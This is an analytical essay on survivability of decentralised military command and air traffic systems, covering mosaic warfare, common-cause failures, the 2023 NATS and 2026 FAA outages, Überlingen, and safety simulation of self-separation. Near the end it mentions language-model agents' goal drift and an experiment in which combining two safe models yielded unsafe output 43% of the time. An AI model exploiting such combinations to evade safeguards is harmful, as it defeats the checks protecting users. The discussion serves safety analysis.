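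The best-known military version is "mosaic warfare", an idea from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017) contrasts an expensive aircraft that does a whole job, and is a serious loss if shot down, with many cheaper pieces that each do part of it. If the enemy destroys some pieces, commanders recombine the rest.

Suppose that damage disables the sensors on five of a force's ten aircraft and the weapons on the other five. None can complete an attack alone, but if they can share data, the five with working sensors can guide the weapons of the other five. Connecting every sensor to every decision-maker and every weapon creates thousands of possible combinations, as Dan Patt, who coined the term "mosaic warfare" with a DARPA colleague, says in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018). But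 a force with five weapons left can still make only five attacks at a time.

Military sources give good support to the premise about headquarters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare* reports that the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, counts a centralised command structure with "vulnerable, single-point communications" among the main US weaknesses. According to DSIAC's *DARPA's Mosaic Warfare*, China's strategy is to hit such critical information nodes.

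Breaking up a headquarters may only move the weak point. Small, short-range drones need a ship or a large aircraft to carry them to the fight, unless they are already stored nearby. They may also need more data from elsewhere. *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014), guidance from a NATO-led multinational project, notes that autonomy reduces the need for constant commands but can increase dependence on other links, such as those to another force's sensors. Advocates can fairly reply that several carriers and several links are harder to destroy than one headquarters, but this only holds if somebody has checked that the links do not all run through the same relay.

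### Carrying on without headquarters

Armed forces already expect junior officers to use their initiative when they lose contact with their superiors. But those officers have no planning staff, so they may make poor decisions or fall back on habits that the enemy can predict. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) propose using software to fill this gap. The commander enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software finds which units can still communicate, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. Those units then "bid" for tasks according to their position and equipment, and the software assembles the bids into a few courses of action. If jamming splits the force, the software divides it into cells, each under a commander who can still reach it.

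The study tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. One team commanded a conventional force using conventional methods. The other had a mosaic force of roughly equal capability, divided among three planning cells that each used a mock-up of the control software. In the third and hardest game, both teams had to wear down a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

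The mosaic teams planned faster, and their planning times varied less. They also carried out more actions at once, though this gap narrowed in the third game after the conventional team began delegating more to its subordinate units, without new software. Players mostly accepted the software's plans, even those with unfamiliar combinations of units. The organisers scored the complexity of each group of units by the number of ways its sensors, command posts and weapons could combine. In the third game, at least three-quarters of the mosaic scores were higher than three-quarters of the conventional ones. The mosaic side reached its objectives after two of the three phases in that game, while the conventional side never did. The mosaic side lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the conventional side's.

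The most important result for survivability is that the mosaic force kept working while many of its parts were destroyed. But this may simply be because it had many cheap units. The games changed the equipment and the method of command together, so it is unclear from them how much of the advantage came from spreading decisions.

None of the study's five hypotheses concerned the loss of a headquarters. The games included jamming, but Clark and colleagues assumed that at least one unit in a mosaic force could hear from its commander periodically and that all units could exchange data. They also assumed that supply, control software and autonomous vehicles would work. The enemy followed a script, the mosaic side had more players, and those players approved the software's proposals without much scrutiny. Clark and colleagues acknowledge these limits. DARPA paid for the study, which Patt co-wrote.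 The games make it plausible that local units could carry on without headquarters, but the researchers did not test this by cutting units off completely.

### Degraded modes in air traffic control

Air traffic services take a less radical approach than letting aircraft separate themselves. They prepare degraded modes of operation, in which controllers work without some of their equipment and usually with less traffic. A controller who loses the tool that predicts conflicts can look for them by eye if there are few enough aircraft. The controller also has to know what has failed, which is harder when a tool has only partly failed.

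*Towards a Reliable Air Traffic Control*, by Nguyen-Duc, Guessoum and colleagues, describes a group of software agents built for this problem and tested in a simulator in 2008. In the main scenario, control centre B loses its connection to the centre that processes everyone's flight data. The conflict-detection tool at neighbouring centre A can no longer check aircraft arriving from B, but it can still check aircraft under A's control. A controller at A who knows only that the tool is faulty will check all the traffic by hand, including the aircraft that the tool could still check.

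Three "sentinel" agents monitor each tool. One looks for faults in the tool's data, one looks for faults in its calculations, and one collects fault messages from the underlying software. Each controller has an assistant agent, which displays a green, yellow or red flag for each tool.

In the scenario, the controller at B enters a change to a flight, but the change never reaches the data centre. B's assistant agent has recorded the change and reports it to a sentinel at B, which passes it to a sentinel at A. The sentinel at A finds no such change in its own data, so the controller at A gets a yellow flag, meaning that the tool is reliable only for local aircraft. The sentinel at A also reports back, and the controller at B gets a red flag. The agents help the controllers keep making traffic decisions by showing them which information they can still trust, but make none of those decisions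 themselves.

In a small experiment, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues showed the scenarios to researchers and professional controllers, but reported no figures for workload or errors. The researchers who saw the scenarios asked whether it would be simpler to keep a duplicate of the lost data. The controllers agreed that information about failed tools would be important, but found it hard to accept that such failures would happen.

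The design also has a weakness, because it depends on the link between A and B. B has lost its connection to the data centre, and the agents can compare information only because the link between them still works. The controllers also pointed out that this kind of network failure would affect all their other tools in the same way as the conflict detector. Those tools provide little backup if they all need the same data.

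### Keeping separated units consistent

Units that lose contact with headquarters usually lose contact with one another too. Clark and colleagues expect their software to exchange data when it can and to predict what other friendly units are doing when it can't. But they warn that separate commanders may set inconsistent priorities, so they advise against splitting closely related tasks between commanders. In Magnuson's article, Patt calls it "really hard" to keep all the pieces working towards one objective without perfect communications.

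Two cells may lose contact when each has half the drones needed to overwhelm a missile battery. The attack will succeed only if both launch together. If each predicts that the other will wait, neither attacks. If one wrongly predicts that the other will attack, it attacks alone and loses its drones. Both could follow the commander's intent and still fail. They could agree on a time beforehand, but they would then be less free to respond to events in the meantime. Limits on what a unit may do when out of contact would reduce the losses from a wrong guess without making one less likely.

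Language-model agents add the risk of goal drift. Two cells could drift in different directions, with no headquarters in contact to compare them.

The easiest way to improve the predictions is to give every cell the same software. A program can predict what a copy of itself would do with the same information much more reliably than it can predict a different program or a tired officer. But shared software also makes it more likely that all the cells will make the same mistake. The third and fourth premises are therefore in tension, and I think this is the hardest problem for the argument.

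### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several units fail at once for the same reason. Even a small chance of such a failure can outweigh the benefit of having spares.

Suppose a force has three units, any one of which can do the job, and each fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all three together. That shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and have a probability of 0.009 per unit, so they disable all three with probability 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The total probability of losing all three is therefore about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times higher than if all failures were independent.

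If *p* is the probability that a unit fails, *β* the fraction of failures that all units share and *n* the number of units, the probability of losing all of them is roughly *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ. Adding units shrinks only the second term. If *p* is 0.01 and a tenth of failures are shared, ten units are hardly safer than three. Cutting the shared fraction to a hundredth lowers the risk of losing all three units to about one in ten thousand.

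Copies of one model have a high shared fraction because they have the same blind spots. A shell or a flat battery disables one drone, but camouflage that fools the recognition model on one drone will probably fool it on the others. Language models can give varied answers to the same question, which helps a little, but copies that were not trained on a certain kind of decoy are all likely to misjudge it. In war, the shared fraction also depends on how hard the enemy looks for such weaknesses, and the enemy can use one captured drone to test ways of fooling the whole fleet.

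A shared database has the same effect even if the programs that read it differ. In January 2023, a damaged file stopped the US system that sends safety notices to pilots. According to a person familiar with the FAA's review, quoted in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by 2 contractors* (2023), technicians switched to a backup, which also failed because it tried to read the same damaged data. The FAA halted departures for about 90 minutes.

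Software updates can also spread a fault. The mix of software on Ukrainian drones that worried West and colleagues makes maintenance and testing harder, but it prevents one bad update from disabling every drone.

Advocates of mosaic warfare partly address this problem by calling for varied equipment and radios that use different signals. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) offers some support from game theory. In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields, and in the basic version the side with the larger force on a battlefield wins it. The RAND researchers found that a force of small units could exploit an opponent that had to move in larger blocks. This advantage survived random breakdowns, although in the simplest version it faded as the forces grew. The published findings do not cover the harder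 case of a fault that every platform shares. Clark and colleagues' design puts the control system on every element of the force, and if every element runs a copy of the same program, varied drones and radios will not protect the force from a fault in it.

In *Command and Control in the Future*, a RAND Europe study for the UK Ministry of Defence, Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024) expect several models of command to operate in parallel. They call for "reversionary" modes, which are simpler methods to fall back on. Paper maps and rehearsed plans are slower to use than the software, but its bugs do not affect them.

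### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

Two large air traffic failures, neither caused by AI, are relevant to these premises because in both, the backups failed along with the main system.

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that prepares flight plans for controllers at NATS, the British air traffic provider, failed. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software needed to find where the flight would leave UK airspace. Two waypoints it checked were missing from the airline's filed plan, so it tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The filed plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

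The software treated this as a critical error and shut down, as its designers intended, to keep doubtful data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The backup was meant mainly to handle hardware faults and gave no protection against a fault in the shared software.

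Controllers kept working in a degraded mode, with four hours of stored flight data that began to go out of date immediately. Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with some 800 that the system handled in a busy hour. According to NATS' own investigation, managers reduced traffic in steps, from 360 flights an hour at 11:00 to 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. NATS recorded no safety incidents, but the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

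Engineers took hours to find the cause, partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time they reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. They called the manufacturer after four hours, and within about half an hour its staff had worked out how to isolate the plan.

NATS defends the shutdown by saying that the software could not determine whether one plan was affected or many. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the main system, but a weaker one for giving the same plan to the backup. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

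More copies of the software would not have helped, since each would have shut down in turn, but a differently written backup might have helped. NATS takes this approach for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that developing, integrating and checking a second version is expensive. NATS also estimated that processing 80% of the normal load by hand would require about 200 extra people, at £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented the entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if a failure on this scale happened every seven to nine years, and NATS expects that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified, but asked NATS to review both its fallback arrangements and its policy on software diversity.

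### The US network fault of November 2026

The American case is in some ways a harder test, because the US system already spreads its decisions. Each of the 22 en-route centers has its own controllers, who can separate aircraft without instructions from a headquarters. Yet on 13 November 2026 a fault in the telecommunications network disrupted 17 of the centers. The fault at times affected both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

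The trouble began while a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford testified that the main fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread over a backup copper line. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable and interrupted radio and radar.

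The FAA stopped departures for more than four hours. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and controllers brought them down safely using the radios and radar that still worked, according to *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* (Military & Aerospace Electronics). Bedford said investigators had found nothing related to AI, according to CBS News reporting cited in *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause* (Iseminger, 2026).

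Blame for the failure is still disputed. L3Harris points to an incompatibility between two types of router. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy, the transportation secretary, says the contractor configured the router wrongly and has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. At a Senate hearing covered in AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, one senator asked why this installation had caused a nationwide failure when 68 earlier ones had not.

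Whoever is right, the fault lay outside the controllers' decision-making. They had the authority and skill to carry on locally, but could not safely handle normal traffic with unreliable radar and radio. A local unit needs information as well as permission to decide. A better decision-support tool at each center would have depended on the same network.

In Britain, two copies of a program made the same mistake separately, whereas in the United States one fault travelled through the connections between sites. Using different software is a good defence against the first kind of failure, but it can make the second more likely, because every boundary between unlike systems is another place for a mismatch. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris blames such a mismatch, while Duffy and the router maker Cisco say that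 the two types can work together, provided they are integrated properly.

L3Harris stabilised the American network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a second site in Texas. Engineers could build in barriers that isolate sites automatically and much sooner. But a center behind such a barrier would have only its own radar, radio and stored data to work with, and stored data can go out of date quickly. The British controllers had four hours of flight plans, which started to go out of date within minutes.

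## What emergent behaviour is, and what air traffic shows about it

Barriers between sites can stop a fault from spreading, but two aircraft can endanger each other with no fault anywhere. Suppose two pilots are flying towards each other at the same height, one heading north and the other south. Each notices the other and turns east to avoid a collision, the northbound pilot by turning right and the southbound pilot by turning left. Either turn alone would have been enough, but because both pilots turn, they are still on course to meet further east.

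An investigator would find nothing wrong with either turn on its own. The usual remedy is a shared rule that both pilots turn right when they meet head-on, so that each knows what the other will do. Without a rule they have to guess, and they sometimes guess wrong. Simulations based on how pilots behave with cockpit traffic displays also suggest that telling pilots to resolve a conflict quickly can make flying less safe.

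Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole that results from the interaction of its parts and that no part shows alone. *Emergent Behaviour* (Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa, 2016), a book chapter on air traffic, uses water as an example: water can be transparent, although a single water molecule cannot. In the earlier example of the two turns, the danger arises only from their combination.

Emergent behaviour can also be good. Blom and colleagues' main example is aviation safety, which comes from how crews, controllers, equipment and procedures work together. Safety has improved for decades while traffic has grown, largely because investigators studied each accident and the industry then changed part of the system, in most cases using emergence without calling it that.

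### Malfunction and surprise

A malfunction occurs when a part fails to do what its designers intended, and the remedy is to repair or replace that part. Emergent harm can occur even when every part works as specified. In the example, replacing either pilot with a better one would not help much, but a rule about how the two interact would.

Whether something is surprising depends on who is watching. Some definitions of emergence, such as one by the philosopher David Chalmers, include surprise, but another philosopher, Mark Bedau, deliberately left it out as too subjective. Separating the two is useful because either can occur without the other. A motorway jam that forms every Monday morning is emergent but surprises nobody. The British flight-planning failure of 2023 surprised the engineers, but the shutdown did not emerge from an interaction between the two copies of the software, because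 a single copy would also have shut down on receiving that flight plan.

### Three kinds of emergence

Bedau sorts emergent properties into three kinds, according to how one could work them out from facts about the parts. Blom and colleagues find all three in aviation.

Analysis alone is enough to predict "resultant" emergence. On some ocean routes, for example, aircraft follow parallel tracks. The risk of collision is a property of the traffic as a whole, but analysts can calculate it from the layout of the tracks, the amount of traffic and statistics on how often aircraft stray far from their assigned path.

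"Weak" emergence can be worked out only by running a simulation. It is common in air traffic because aircraft depend on the same controllers, data and weather, and on one another's decisions. One pilot's late turn changes the controller's next instruction, which changes what a second pilot does, and no formula gives the result directly. The simulations used in aviation include random events, so they can estimate how often two aircraft will come too close but cannot predict which two. Bedau had simulations without chance in mind, so aviation researchers use his term slightly more broadly than he did.

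"Strong" emergence cannot be derived even by simulation. Bedau's example is consciousness, and he considers the scientific case for this kind of emergence poor. Blom and colleagues nevertheless classify an airline's safety culture as strongly emergent because simulation has not revealed what causes what in it. That is thin evidence, since it may only mean that nobody has built the right simulation yet. Weak emergence matters most to airspace designers, because they can find it by simulation before the system enters service but will miss it if they only inspect the parts.

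A sudden collapse of traffic flow is one example. On a busy road, a small increase in the number of cars can make speeds drop abruptly, so that fewer cars get through than before. Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition. It is largely absent from air traffic because flow managers cap the number of aircraft, but it appears in simulations without the cap. Managing flow, the job that SMART supports, therefore reduces delays and also keeps traffic below the density at which such a collapse begins.

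### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on courses that crossed almost at right angles. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone while his colleague rested, a practice their employer had tolerated for years on quiet night shifts.

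Both aircraft carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, radar and radio.

| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Captain tells the pilot flying to descend | |
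| 36 | | Aircraft starts down just as TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | | Crew begins to descend |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the instruction to climb; captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction to descend | Crew acknowledges and keeps descending | |
| 22 | | | TCAS calls for a faster descent, and the crew complies |
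| 13 | | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died. By then each had descended about 1,100 feet. If either had stayed level while the other descended, they would have passed with roughly that much height between them. The collision resembles the example of the two turns in this respect. The two TCAS units had coordinated opposite manoeuvres, but the controller was not part of that coordination. The Boeing's crew first told Zurich of its descent 13 seconds before the collision.

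People also made mistakes. The BFU names as immediate causes that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS instruction. The controller also told that crew the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. But the BFU also lists systemic causes, including incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international rules were ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently. One crew could therefore trust the controller and another trust TCAS, each believing it was doing the right thing. The collision is best described as emergent behaviour triggered by ordinary errors.

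The international rules have since given TCAS clear priority over the controller. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a lesson written for pilots, crews trained in the United States had long followed this practice. Like the rule about turning right, the change lets each crew assume that the other will carry out its half of the manoeuvre, without making any part of the system more reliable.

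A rule does not guarantee that everyone follows it. In June 2011, an Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern, after a controller's clearance put them on converging paths. One crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigators' findings that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

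### When people hold different pictures

At Überlingen, the controller and the two crews were acting on different understandings of the same situation. "Situation awareness" is researchers' term for a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Differences between people's situation awareness are especially dangerous when nobody is able to notice them.

Blom and colleagues give an everyday example. A controller clears an aircraft to climb to 31,000 feet, but the pilot hears 32,000 and enters that in the flight management system. The system works perfectly but passes on the error, flying the aircraft to 32,000 feet, where the controller has already put another aircraft. The controller finds out only when the first aircraft fails to level off at 31,000 feet, and by then little time is left. Blom and colleagues compare this to the party game in which players whisper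 a sentence from one to the next, except that here some of the players are machines.

To find out what a realistic simulation has to include, researchers identified which kinds of model could represent each hazard in a large collection of aviation hazards. Models of differences in situation awareness covered the most, at 41.4% of the hazards, followed by models of technical failures and changes of system mode at 19.9%, and models of basic human errors, such as slips and lapses, at 18%. The shares for the five most useful kinds of model add up to slightly more than 100%, so some hazards evidently count under more than one. These are shares of the hazards listed, not of accidents, but they suggest that a safety analysis limited to broken equipment and individual mistakes would leave out a great deal.

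### An alert that made little difference

Safety analysts have traditionally used event trees. The analyst starts with something going wrong, such as an aircraft crossing a runway by mistake, adds a branch for each safeguard that might work or fail, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013), in *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, applied an event tree and a simulation to the same runway crossing and got considerably different results. The airport's alerting system, which warns the controller of a conflict on the runway, reduced risk greatly in early event-tree assessments but only slightly in the simulation.

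The main reason is that safeguards tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose that pilots fail to resolve one conflict in 100, and that the alert would give a timely warning in 90% of all conflicts. If the two are independent, the alert cuts collisions tenfold. But the conflicts that pilots fail to resolve are often those that leave hardly any time, and in these the alert or the controller's radio call may also come too late. If the alert works in only 10% of them, it cuts collisions by a factor of just 1.1. In the other 99 conflicts, it warns pilots about a conflict they are already resolving. These numbers are invented, but the simulation showed the same pattern. An analyst could in principle include such dependencies in an event tree, but would first have to know about them.

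In *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation* (2013), Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues used an agent-based model to work out how much each safeguard against a runway collision contributes. The "agents" in such models include people as well as programs. In the simulated scenario, one aircraft is taking off while another taxis towards a crossing 1,000 metres from the start of the runway. The taxiing pilot does not realise that the taxiway crosses the runway. Four safeguards can prevent a collision: the taxiing pilot looking out, the pilot taking off looking out, the controller watching the runway, and the automatic alerts to the controller. The researchers switched these on and off in all 16 combinations and simulated each one a million times.

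About 1.7 in 10,000 of these encounters ended in a collision when everything was working. The table shows how the risk rose when safeguards were missing.

| Missing safeguard | Risk compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 1.1 times |
| Controller's own watch (alerts still work) | 1.1 times |
| Lookout by the pilot taking off | 1.9 times |
| Lookout by the pilot taking off, and alerts | 12.5 times |
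| Lookout by the taxiing pilot | about 60 times |
| All four | 556 times |

The fourth row shows the interaction most clearly. If the effects of losing the alerts and losing the departing pilot's lookout multiplied, the risk would roughly double. It rose more than twelvefold, because the alerts matter a good deal when that pilot is not looking. They reach the departing pilot in time more often than they reach the taxiing pilot, who is usually already crossing when the controller calls. When neither the departing pilot nor the controller is watching, the alerts cut the risk by a factor of 46.

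The factor of 1.1 is uncertain. A million runs at the normal rate produce about 170 collisions, and 1.1 times as many is 187. Chance alone could produce a difference of 17, so the alerts may have had no effect in the normal case. The sample is still large enough to rule out the tenfold benefit that one might expect if the safeguards were independent.

The model assumes good visibility, which helps pilots see hazards themselves, so the alerts could prove more valuable in fog. There is also no record of real collisions to check the model's results against. But the study supports a general point about decision-support systems, that the value of a warning depends on what people would have noticed without it. Earlier simulations of this crossing with human participants had not shown how small the alerts' effect was.

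### The dispute over free flight

Free flight is the idea that pilots should keep their own aircraft separated, without a controller directing them. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, set it out in 1995. Each cockpit would have an Airborne Separation Assistance System, a decision-support system that detects conflicts and proposes ways to avoid them. Supporters believed that such traffic could safely become very dense, while opponents believed that it would be unsafe at those densities. Both claims concerned emergent behaviour, and for years neither side could show that the other was wrong.

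*In Search of Positive Emergent Behaviour of Air Traffic* (Blom, 2014) describes an early design for air traffic over the Mediterranean that did well in flight simulator trials with pilots and in an analysis of its technical requirements, but researchers who estimated its accident risk in very dense traffic got an unfavourable result. Each aircraft resolved conflicts only with its nearest neighbour, so a turn away from one aircraft can lead straight towards another. A trial of ordinary length may never include the rare chain of such turns that ends in a collision.

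A later design, called A3 for Advanced Autonomous Aircraft, takes all surrounding aircraft into account and has four layers.

1. **Flow control.** A central organisation keeps the number of aircraft in each area within what the other layers can handle.
2. **Trajectory planning.** Each aircraft broadcasts a plan of its route, height and timing. The software looks for conflicts about ten minutes ahead. The aircraft nearer its destination has priority, and the other must find a plan that is free of conflicts for 15 minutes. If it cannot, it takes the least bad plan and broadcasts that it is "handicapped", which raises its priority.
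3. **Tactical resolution.** If a conflict remains about three minutes ahead, any aircraft that detects it must change course at once, without waiting for the others.
4. **Collision avoidance.** As a last resort, the aircraft climbs or descends rapidly.

The first and last layers already exist in today's air traffic, while the middle two would be new. The priority rule in the planning layer prevents the problem of the two turns, because only one aircraft has to move. The tactical layer has no such rule, so two aircraft can react at the same moment, and it is hard to tell from the design how often their manoeuvres would clash.

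### Simulating one-in-a-billion events

An hour of flight involves about 100 actions by pilots and ten by controllers. Incidents happen about once in 10,000 flight hours, accidents about once in ten million, and mid-air collisions about once in a billion. Trials with people cover the actions of pilots and controllers well but don't cover mid-air collisions at all.

Ordinary computer simulation is much faster but has the same difficulty. In Monte Carlo simulation, the computer runs the model *N* times with different random numbers, counts the collisions, *C*, and estimates the risk as *C*/*N*. Its great advantage over an event tree is that nobody has to list the dangerous sequences in advance. They turn up in the runs, but very rarely. A computer that simulated 100 flight hours every second would take nearly four months, on average, to produce a single collision. Estimating the rate to within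 about 10% requires around 100 collisions, which would take more than 30 years, and a change to the design would mean starting again.

Blom and colleagues describe a way round this called the interacting particle system. It divides the path to a collision into stages that every collision must pass through, such as a predicted conflict, a loss of separation and a near miss.

1. The computer starts many copies of the traffic and runs each until it reaches the first stage or ends safely.
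2. It records the fraction that reached the stage and discards the rest.
3. It duplicates the surviving copies until there are as many as before, and gives each new random numbers so that they develop differently from then on.
4. It repeats this for each later stage, up to the collision itself.
5. It multiplies the recorded fractions together.

If one copy in 100 gets through each of the first four stages and one in ten gets through the fifth, the probability of a collision is 0.01⁴ × 0.1, or one in a billion. With 10,000 copies per stage, the computer needs only 50,000 partial runs to estimate it.

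The method gives an unbiased answer only if the model's state at the moment of copying contains everything that affects what happens next. For air traffic, this includes the positions of the aircraft and what each simulated pilot believes and is about to do. The researchers therefore write their models in a mathematical form that guarantees this.

### What the A3 simulations showed

The A3 model represents each aircraft with five agents: the aircraft itself, its guidance and control, its separation software and two pilots. All aircraft share the same weather and the same communication and navigation systems. The researchers placed eight aircraft in a box of airspace and surrounded it with copies of itself, so the traffic had no edge. They then shrank the box to make the traffic denser.

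In the model, at three times the density of a busy en-route sector in 2005, almost every aircraft came within 5.3 nautical miles of another in each flight hour, but very few came much closer than the 5-mile minimum. The probability of an encounter fell steeply between 5.3 and 4.3 miles, mostly because of the tactical layer. Aircraft came within about 3.3 miles of each other, two-thirds of the minimum, much less often in the model than they do in controlled British airspace, where today's traffic is far lighter.

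The probability hardly fell further between 4.3 miles and about 1 mile. Blom and colleagues attribute this plateau to the limited reliability of the technical systems that support the separation software. When those systems fail, mostly chance determines how close two aircraft pass. Engineers would have to make these systems more reliable to improve the design's safety further, because a better method of avoiding conflicts would not lower the plateau.

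The researchers then made conditions worse in three ways:

- **More traffic.** They raised the density step by step from three to six times the 2005 level and found no sudden breakdown. According to Blom, flights became less efficient, but only gradually.
- **Wrong wind forecasts.** Systematic errors of up to 30 metres per second, about 60 knots, made the steep fall slightly less steep and shifted the curve by about 1 mile. NASA researchers had found that a planning layer working alone would need an extra 3 miles between planned paths to cope with large wind errors.
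- **A failed planning layer.** With the planning layer not working properly, the steep fall disappeared completely, and the probability declined only slowly with distance.

The last and least obvious result was that the tactical layer works so well only because the planning layer leaves it few and simple conflicts. When everything is working, the planning layer makes no visible contribution of its own to the curve, so an engineer looking only at that curve might conclude that the layer was dispensable. Blom and Bakker (2015), in *Safety Evaluation of Advanced Self-Separation Under Very High En Route Traffic Demand*, credit the design's safety to the "remarkably good collaboration" between the two layers. Blom and colleagues report that the tactical layer dealt with leftover problems better than A3's designers had expected, which makes this a case of beneficial emergent behaviour discovered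 before the system was built.

The dependence also means that the tactical layer is a poor substitute for the planning layer if that layer fails. The planning layer needs every aircraft to broadcast its plan, so a fault in the shared communications could weaken both layers at once, which in survivability terms would be a common-cause failure.

### What the model leaves out

The case for free flight seems to depend on the design, since the same method gave a bad result for the Mediterranean design and a good one for A3. Blom therefore goes too far in concluding that the findings decide the dispute in favour of free flight's supporters. Self-separation may not be the deciding factor either. In later simulations, the same researchers moved the planning and tactical layers to the ground, and that version could also handle heavy traffic safely, though the airborne version had marked advantages.

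The risk analysis covered only the two middle layers and left out collision avoidance. This makes the estimate cautious in one respect, since TCAS would presumably prevent some of the simulated collisions, but it also omits any conflict between TCAS and the tactical layer. At Überlingen, an instruction meant to separate two aircraft contradicted one from the collision-avoidance system. Under A3, every aircraft would carry one system for separation and another for collision avoidance, and the simulations cannot show how often their instructions would conflict. The random traffic also included no climbing or descending aircraft, which are often harder to predict.

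A more basic limit is that simulation can reveal unexpected combinations of known hazards, as it did on the runway, but not hazards that nobody put into the model. Analysts partly compensate by listing the ways in which the model differs from reality, asking pilots and controllers how large each difference is, testing how sensitive the risk is to it, and widening the range of their estimate accordingly. This works only for hazards that somebody can name. If nobody has thought of a particular software fault, the estimated risk will be the same whether the fault exists or not. ComplexWorld's *Complexity Challenges in ATM*, in which outside experts assess European research in the field, lists comparing such models with reality as a challenge still to be addressed. For A3, there is no real traffic to compare the model with.

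*iFly in BlueSky* (van Baardwijk, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, rebuilt A3's method in an open-source simulator and compared it with a method that uses only the aircraft's current positions and speeds, not their plans. A3 produced far fewer conflicts and losses of separation at all three traffic densities. It also had a much weaker domino effect, in which resolving one conflict creates another. These results support the earlier finding about the value of shared plans. The test used different software from the earlier work, but it was not fully independent because Blom was one of the thesis's supervisors.

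One unfavourable result was that aircraft that lost separation under A3 came closer together than under the other method. This may be partly because A3 resolves the mild cases and leaves only the severe ones, in which case the larger intrusions are not a sign of a defect. But a method with rare, severe failures needs a different backup from one with frequent, minor failures, and counting losses of separation alone would not show the difference in severity.

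All of these simulations rely on knowing the rules by which each aircraft reacts. Researchers could also simulate aircraft that use learned policies, but every retraining might change how the aircraft respond to one another, and the risk analysis would have to start again. The learning agents that Carvell and colleagues trained handled at most two aircraft. A domino effect could not have appeared however long the training lasted, because it requires a turn that pushes an aircraft into the path of a third.

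## Emergent behaviour among military agents

Researchers could study domino effects among aircraft because they knew the rule each aircraft followed. Military designers only sometimes know the rules that agents follow. When several agents on one side work on a plan together, one organisation usually chooses them all, but the agents exchange free text whose content nobody specified. In a drone swarm, designers write the rules by which each drone reacts to its neighbours, so they can simulate the result. When opposing systems react to each other, each side knows only the rules its own systems follow.

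### Agents working together on one side

In conventional software, engineers decide in advance what one component may send to another, and testers can check it. A language-model agent passes on whatever text it generates, and the next agent has to interpret it. Richard and colleagues describe four ways this can cause problems that testing each agent separately would miss.

Sometimes nobody can trace a group's behaviour to any one agent. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with two language models that both seemed safe. Attackers got unsafe output from each model alone less than 3% of the time, but 43% of the time when they combined the two. The attackers combined the models deliberately, which differs from a headquarters doing so by accident.

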